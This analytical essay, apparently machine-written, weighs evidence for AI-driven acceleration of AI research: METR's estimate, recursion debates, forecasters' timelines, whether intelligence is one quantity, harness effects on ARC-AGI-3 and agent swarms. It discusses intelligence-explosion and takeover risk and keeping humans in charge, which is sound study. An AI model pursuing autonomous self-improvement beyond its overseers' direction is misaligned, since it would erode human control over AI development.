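OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself defined the intern milestone, measured it and declared it met, but the published intervention rate is useful, and a fall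 in that rate would be more informative than another milestone.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He had to assume that each line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no wordier, which is doubtful once machines write most of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

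### Weak and strong recursion

Soon after METR's assessment, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that people were confusing weak recursion with strong recursion. He stressed that the views were only his own. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with people, who pass on knowledge but don't design better brains for their children.

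Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. One of his reasons is that METR refers to "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers usually do the specifying. But METR used the phrase for the tasks on which it measures finished models, not for the work AI does in the laboratory. Even if an AI ran the whole research programme, the models it produced could still be tested on tasks that people wrote. METR's finding that AI mostly assists people supports Ball's conclusion much better.

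Ball also argues that the process is limited by the capital that companies can raise. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but AI agents that write code, design experiments and analyse results also need computing power to run, and every leading company has increased that enormously. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, also in a personal capacity, similarly said that spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. This is a serious objection to treating the whole AI contribution as self-improvement, because only some of the gain came from better agents, which the loop requires. The rest came from buying more hours of agents' time, which could level off when budgets do.

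The distinction helps in deciding who is in control, which is Ball's main concern, since he wants humans to remain in charge of AI companies. It helps less in judging whether an explosion is coming, because Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its pace, and progress could become very fast while people still approved every major decision. Ball himself thinks that weak recursion might make capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than they ever have. He is a colleague of the people who build such systems, so he has an interest in the view that using AI to improve AI is normal, but anyone can check his argument, and he favours mandatory audits and outside evaluators.

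### Researchers and forecasters

In August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with code, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs complete research cycles. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow and when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

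Field and colleagues collected informed opinions rather than polling the field. They invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They told participants that an intelligence explosion meant self-sustaining, exponential growth, whereas Good's argument has often led people to expect something faster.

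The interviews help explain why outsiders might miss an acceleration. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants gave two reasons for withholding models, the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, which a company can either sell to customers or use for its own research. One start-up founder disagreed, saying that companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and cannot afford to hold back products. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit what the largest group expected, although a company may also hold a model back only long enough to test it.

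METR's assessment led several forecasters to move their dates sharply, as Zvi recorded in a later post. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, around 2030. His median is now 2027. The group's forecasters all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fictional timeline the group published in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the recent trends only about a 4 per cent chance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

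The AI Futures Project names METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on its new dates, so treating these forecasts as further evidence of an acceleration would count much of the same evidence twice. A three-year shift is also a large change to base on METR's estimate, since METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3. Zvi, whose own timelines are short, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He suspects that many people were correcting for having ignored earlier signs. That would make the size of the shift more reasonable, but it would also mean that METR's numbers explain less of it than the forecasters say.

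### Telling a loop from a one-time gain

Progress can average 1.9 times the old pace over a year in several ways. In the table, the old pace is 1. In the lasting step, the pace jumps to 1.9 and stays there. In the growing loop, it starts at 1, reaches 2.8 by the end of the first year and keeps rising at the same rate. In the fading gain, it jumps to 2.8 at the start, falls back to 1 within the year and remains there.

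| | First half-year | Second half-year | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting step | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Growing loop | 1.45 | 2.35 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Fading gain | 2.35 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The average for the first year cannot tell these apart, though the second year's progress differs by a factor of almost four.

A fading gain is plausible. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth in time horizons partly to reinforcement learning, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had used little computing power for this kind of training, so they could increase it many times over without buying many more chips. Raising its share of a company's training computing power from 1 to 50 per cent is a fiftyfold increase, but after that reallocation can at most double it. Total training computing power need not grow any faster during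 this shift, so METR's finding about that total does not by itself rule out such a gain.

A permanent doubling also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, a process dies out if each improvement sets off less than one further improvement. If each sets off 0.47 others, the total is 1 + 0.47 + 0.22 and so on, or about 1.9. Human researchers would then get nearly twice as much progress from their work, but progress would stop soon after they did. Better AI may raise the 0.47, so it is risky to assume the process will die out.

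In a self-sustaining loop, the pace of AI development would keep rising even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and experiments, and the spending on agents all stayed level. Each rise would follow a better internal model, after a delay while staff put it to use and the next model finished training. People would have to intervene in a shrinking share of tasks, including the choice of research questions. With a one-time gain, the pace would level off or fall once the new tool or method was in general use, even as the models kept improving. A deliberate pause would make the two cases harder to tell apart, because it would lower the pace for reasons unrelated to the loop.

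Companies rarely hold their inputs constant, so an analyst would have to estimate how much of each rise came from extra spending. Anthropic has the figures for that, and METR has seen many of them. Even with those figures, an estimate from half a year of scores would have a wider interval than the 1.5 to 2.8 obtained from a full year. Distinguishing between the rows of the table will probably take at least another year of results, on harder tests, because the current ones are becoming too easy for the best models.

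## Whether machine intelligence is one quantity held by one mind

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before relies on a single score for each model. Kelly would deny that a mind has such a score, and Evans and colleagues would add that intelligence belongs to groups. This disagreement divides the critics of anthropocentrism from the proponents of an explosion more deeply than the dispute over human level, a concept Good's argument does not need. His conclusion that human intelligence would fall far behind does require that gains in designing AI bring gains in most other abilities. If every ability takes separate work to improve, or if a model gets much of its ability from the software and other agents around it, a machine that improves itself may gain much less than Good expected.

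### Forty-one tests and one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but most models have taken only some of them. A plain average would favour a model that had taken only the easy ones. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

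*expected score* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the test separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The tests ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but *α* is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model at 140 on the index should score about 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. At 150, it should score about 72 and 59 per cent.

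Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. It then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method does not guarantee a good fit, because one number per model would predict scores badly if models' abilities were unrelated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that a single number cannot cleanly capture capability. Theirs still predicts scores well, with an average R² of 0.71 for tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean that both rank the models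 in the same order. Tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same field (0.79).

### Why the scores rise together

Some of this agreement between tests comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2019 is worse at almost everything than one from 2025, so when a sample includes both, scores on different tests will correlate even if the tests measure separate abilities. In a group of toddlers and adults, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary for the same reason.

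Comparing models from the same period reduces the problem. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most among models. Psychologists use such methods to study *g*, the common factor in human intelligence tests, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Across 19 language models and five tests, Krakauer's first component accounted for 90 per cent. He then divided the models by period and used four tests. The first component accounted for 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. By the time of this last group, companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering.

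That decline would support the critics, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Even with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would account for roughly 60 per cent of the variation, so his last figure cannot show whether the common factor has weakened or nearly disappeared.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same technique to a larger and more varied set of tests. The first component accounts for about half the variation. The second is of borderline statistical significance, and models score high on it if they are good at long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Several Claude models did better than predicted at coding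 and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

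Good's conclusion follows more easily in the deep world, where a machine that raised the common ability would improve at science and politics along with AI research. In Chalmers's terms, *G* and *H* would be linked. But an explosion could also spread through the contingent world if automated researchers built training tasks for one skill after another. Progress would be faster where a computer can check the answers, so contingency would make the explosion uneven but would not necessarily prevent it.

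Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual skill that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This would favour the deep world if they did, and the contingent one if models improved only after targeted training. Outsiders would find the test hard to run because they don't know what is in a company's training data.

### People and models on the same tests

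Adding people to the data makes a single scale much harder to defend. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract visual puzzles but barely better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. Under Epoch AI's formula, the more capable test-taker should do better on both tests, so no choice of numbers can reproduce this pattern.

In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rated each test-taker on four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question-answering. The four numbers predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did. At the end of August 2026, the leading models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning.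 On fluid intelligence they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

These positions are uncertain. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to assume an order among the human groups and improvement within each family of models. In four of their ten runs, the best models were below the average person on fluid intelligence. Broad recall also raises scores on the scientific axis. On one chemistry test, experts with chemistry doctorates scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent, but few people would conclude that the model was the better chemist.

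Performance can also be uneven within one profession. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes 2026 models as "extraordinarily jagged even within software engineering", able to solve open mathematical problems but with worse judgement than an intern in many areas. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the four-ability result better than it fits a single ranking.

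Kelly was therefore right that one number cannot rank people and machines, but that doesn't mean no machine can surpass us. A machine that beat the best people on every dimension of intelligence, as Good's definition requires, would be ahead however anyone weighted those dimensions.

### Yardsticks made from people

Anthropocentrism is easier to find in measurements of AI than in Good's argument. METR measures a model's ability as a time horizon, in hours of skilled human work. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. The designers chose games that people can solve and tried them on about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

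These are sensible ways to test whether a machine can do human work, but they become much less useful far above human level. METR calls time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level by spring 2026. Longer tasks would extend the range, but a skilled person would have to spend a month on a month-long task to time it, and problems that no person can solve can't be timed this way.

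ARC-AGI-3 has nearly reached its limit too. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. A later model could use even fewer, but every game requires a minimum number of moves, so a far better model might score only slightly higher.

The Epoch index has no human unit, but Lewis (2026) explains a different problem with it in *General capability*. The index's formula counts a rise from 27 to 50 per cent as one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two, after allowing for the test's slope. These distances depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well, and if each test may have its own curve, the data establish only the order of the models.

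The choice of scale matters a great deal for claims about an explosion. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score *C*, on its original scale, predicts METR's time horizon fairly well through the formula

*time horizon* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, a steady linear pace that multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. Lewis calculates that if capability were proportional to the time horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled likewise depends on the assumption that a point on the index means the same amount of improvement at every level.

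A ranking is enough to show that machines have passed people at a given task, but a claim that intelligence is accelerating needs a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful. Quantities that have their own units, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed result, are safer evidence. They can show that research is getting faster without measuring how intelligent anything is.

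### A debate inside one model

Even if intelligence is many abilities, a single machine could have them all. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues present evidence that reasoning is social even inside one model. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to conventional models, including one from each reasoning model's family. They then used another AI model to check the text each model produced while working toward an answer for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and reconciliations.

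After Kim and colleagues controlled for the problem and the length of the text, questions with answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's output than in that of its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Changes of viewpoint were 21.3 points more common, and reconciliations 19.1 points. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B.

To test whether conversation improves the answers, they altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that separates this activity into thousands of patterns, and chose one that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" The model then played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy over 1,024 problems from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it in the opposite direction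 lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

The doubling may have less to do with conversation than with surprise. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also led the model to check its results against the target much more often, which a single careful thinker does too. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies account for less than a quarter of the effect, but this estimate depends on how accurately another AI model identified those strategies.

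In a further experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was trained with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy at Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and disagreements became more frequent although they were not rewarded. Copies first trained on written dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, reaching 38 per cent accuracy against 28 per cent early in training. Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, showed a larger gap later in training, with 40 per cent against 18 per cent.

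These experiments are good evidence that a conversational format can help small models learn simple tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits on model size and task, and they take no position on whether the text is a debate among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a debate. All the voices come from one network that developers trained towards one goal, so a proponent of the single mind can regard the debate as a technique that mind uses.

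### Ability outside the model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise the opposite possibility, that one model is less than a whole mind. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The widely reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from runs that differed in reasoning effort as well as harness.

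| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so the share of the ability that lies outside the model varies with effort. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Publicity for the model obscured the harness's contribution. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

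OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

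A person who forgot every thought between moves would also play badly, but that wouldn't mean her intelligence had been in her memory alone. The adapter only gives the model back its own work. The model matters too, since Sol did far worse than Astra with similar settings, though the two played different sets of games. The results support treating the model and its memory as one system, which is a modest extension of the single mind rather than a society.

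Someone other than the model's developer may be able to build the missing part. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the group's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents is promoting its own software, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Models can also build some of the harness themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A better harness needs no new training run, so this kind of self-improvement avoids months of delay. But some of the gains can happen only once, because restoring a model's memory a second time achieves nothing.

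### Whether a society of agents could explode

A group of agents can beat one agent simply by trying more often. Suppose each copy of a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, the copies fail independently, and a computer can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If instead every copy can solve the same fifth of the problems and none can solve the rest, ten copies do no better than one. Without a reliable check, the group has to choose among its answers, and a majority vote would often be wrong.

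One agent could make the ten attempts in turn, so a fair comparison would give the group and the single agent the same model, tools and total computing power. Few such comparisons are public. Google claimed that a team of agents built an operating system, but it included no single-agent run for comparison. Pathways AI speculates that users might soon direct swarms of agents as large as organisations.

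If groups kept their advantage in a fair comparison and lost it when their members could not communicate, that would support Evans and colleagues. If a single agent with a good memory did equally well, the main benefit of a group would be speed, which would still be valuable to an AI company but would not show that intelligence is social.

An intelligence made up of many agents could also explode, depending on how much the agents duplicate one another's work. In the growth equation for AI research, the exponent *a* describes how much adding effort speeds up research, and *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if their ratio, *r* = *a*/*b*, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *b* is 0.7 and doubling the number of agents makes research 1.8 times as fast, *a* is about 0.85 and *r* is about 1.2, so progress accelerates. If the agents duplicate so much work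 that doubling their number makes research only 1.5 times as fast, *a* is about 0.58 and *r* is about 0.84, so progress slows.

Coordination therefore affects whether an explosion happens, as well as what form it takes. A thousand agents that all consulted one another would form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand would form about four times as many. Groups that large would need to divide the work, as human organisations do. The rules and institutions that Evans and colleagues want for agents could make a society of machines easier to control, but if they also reduced duplicated work, they would raise *a* and make an explosion more likely.
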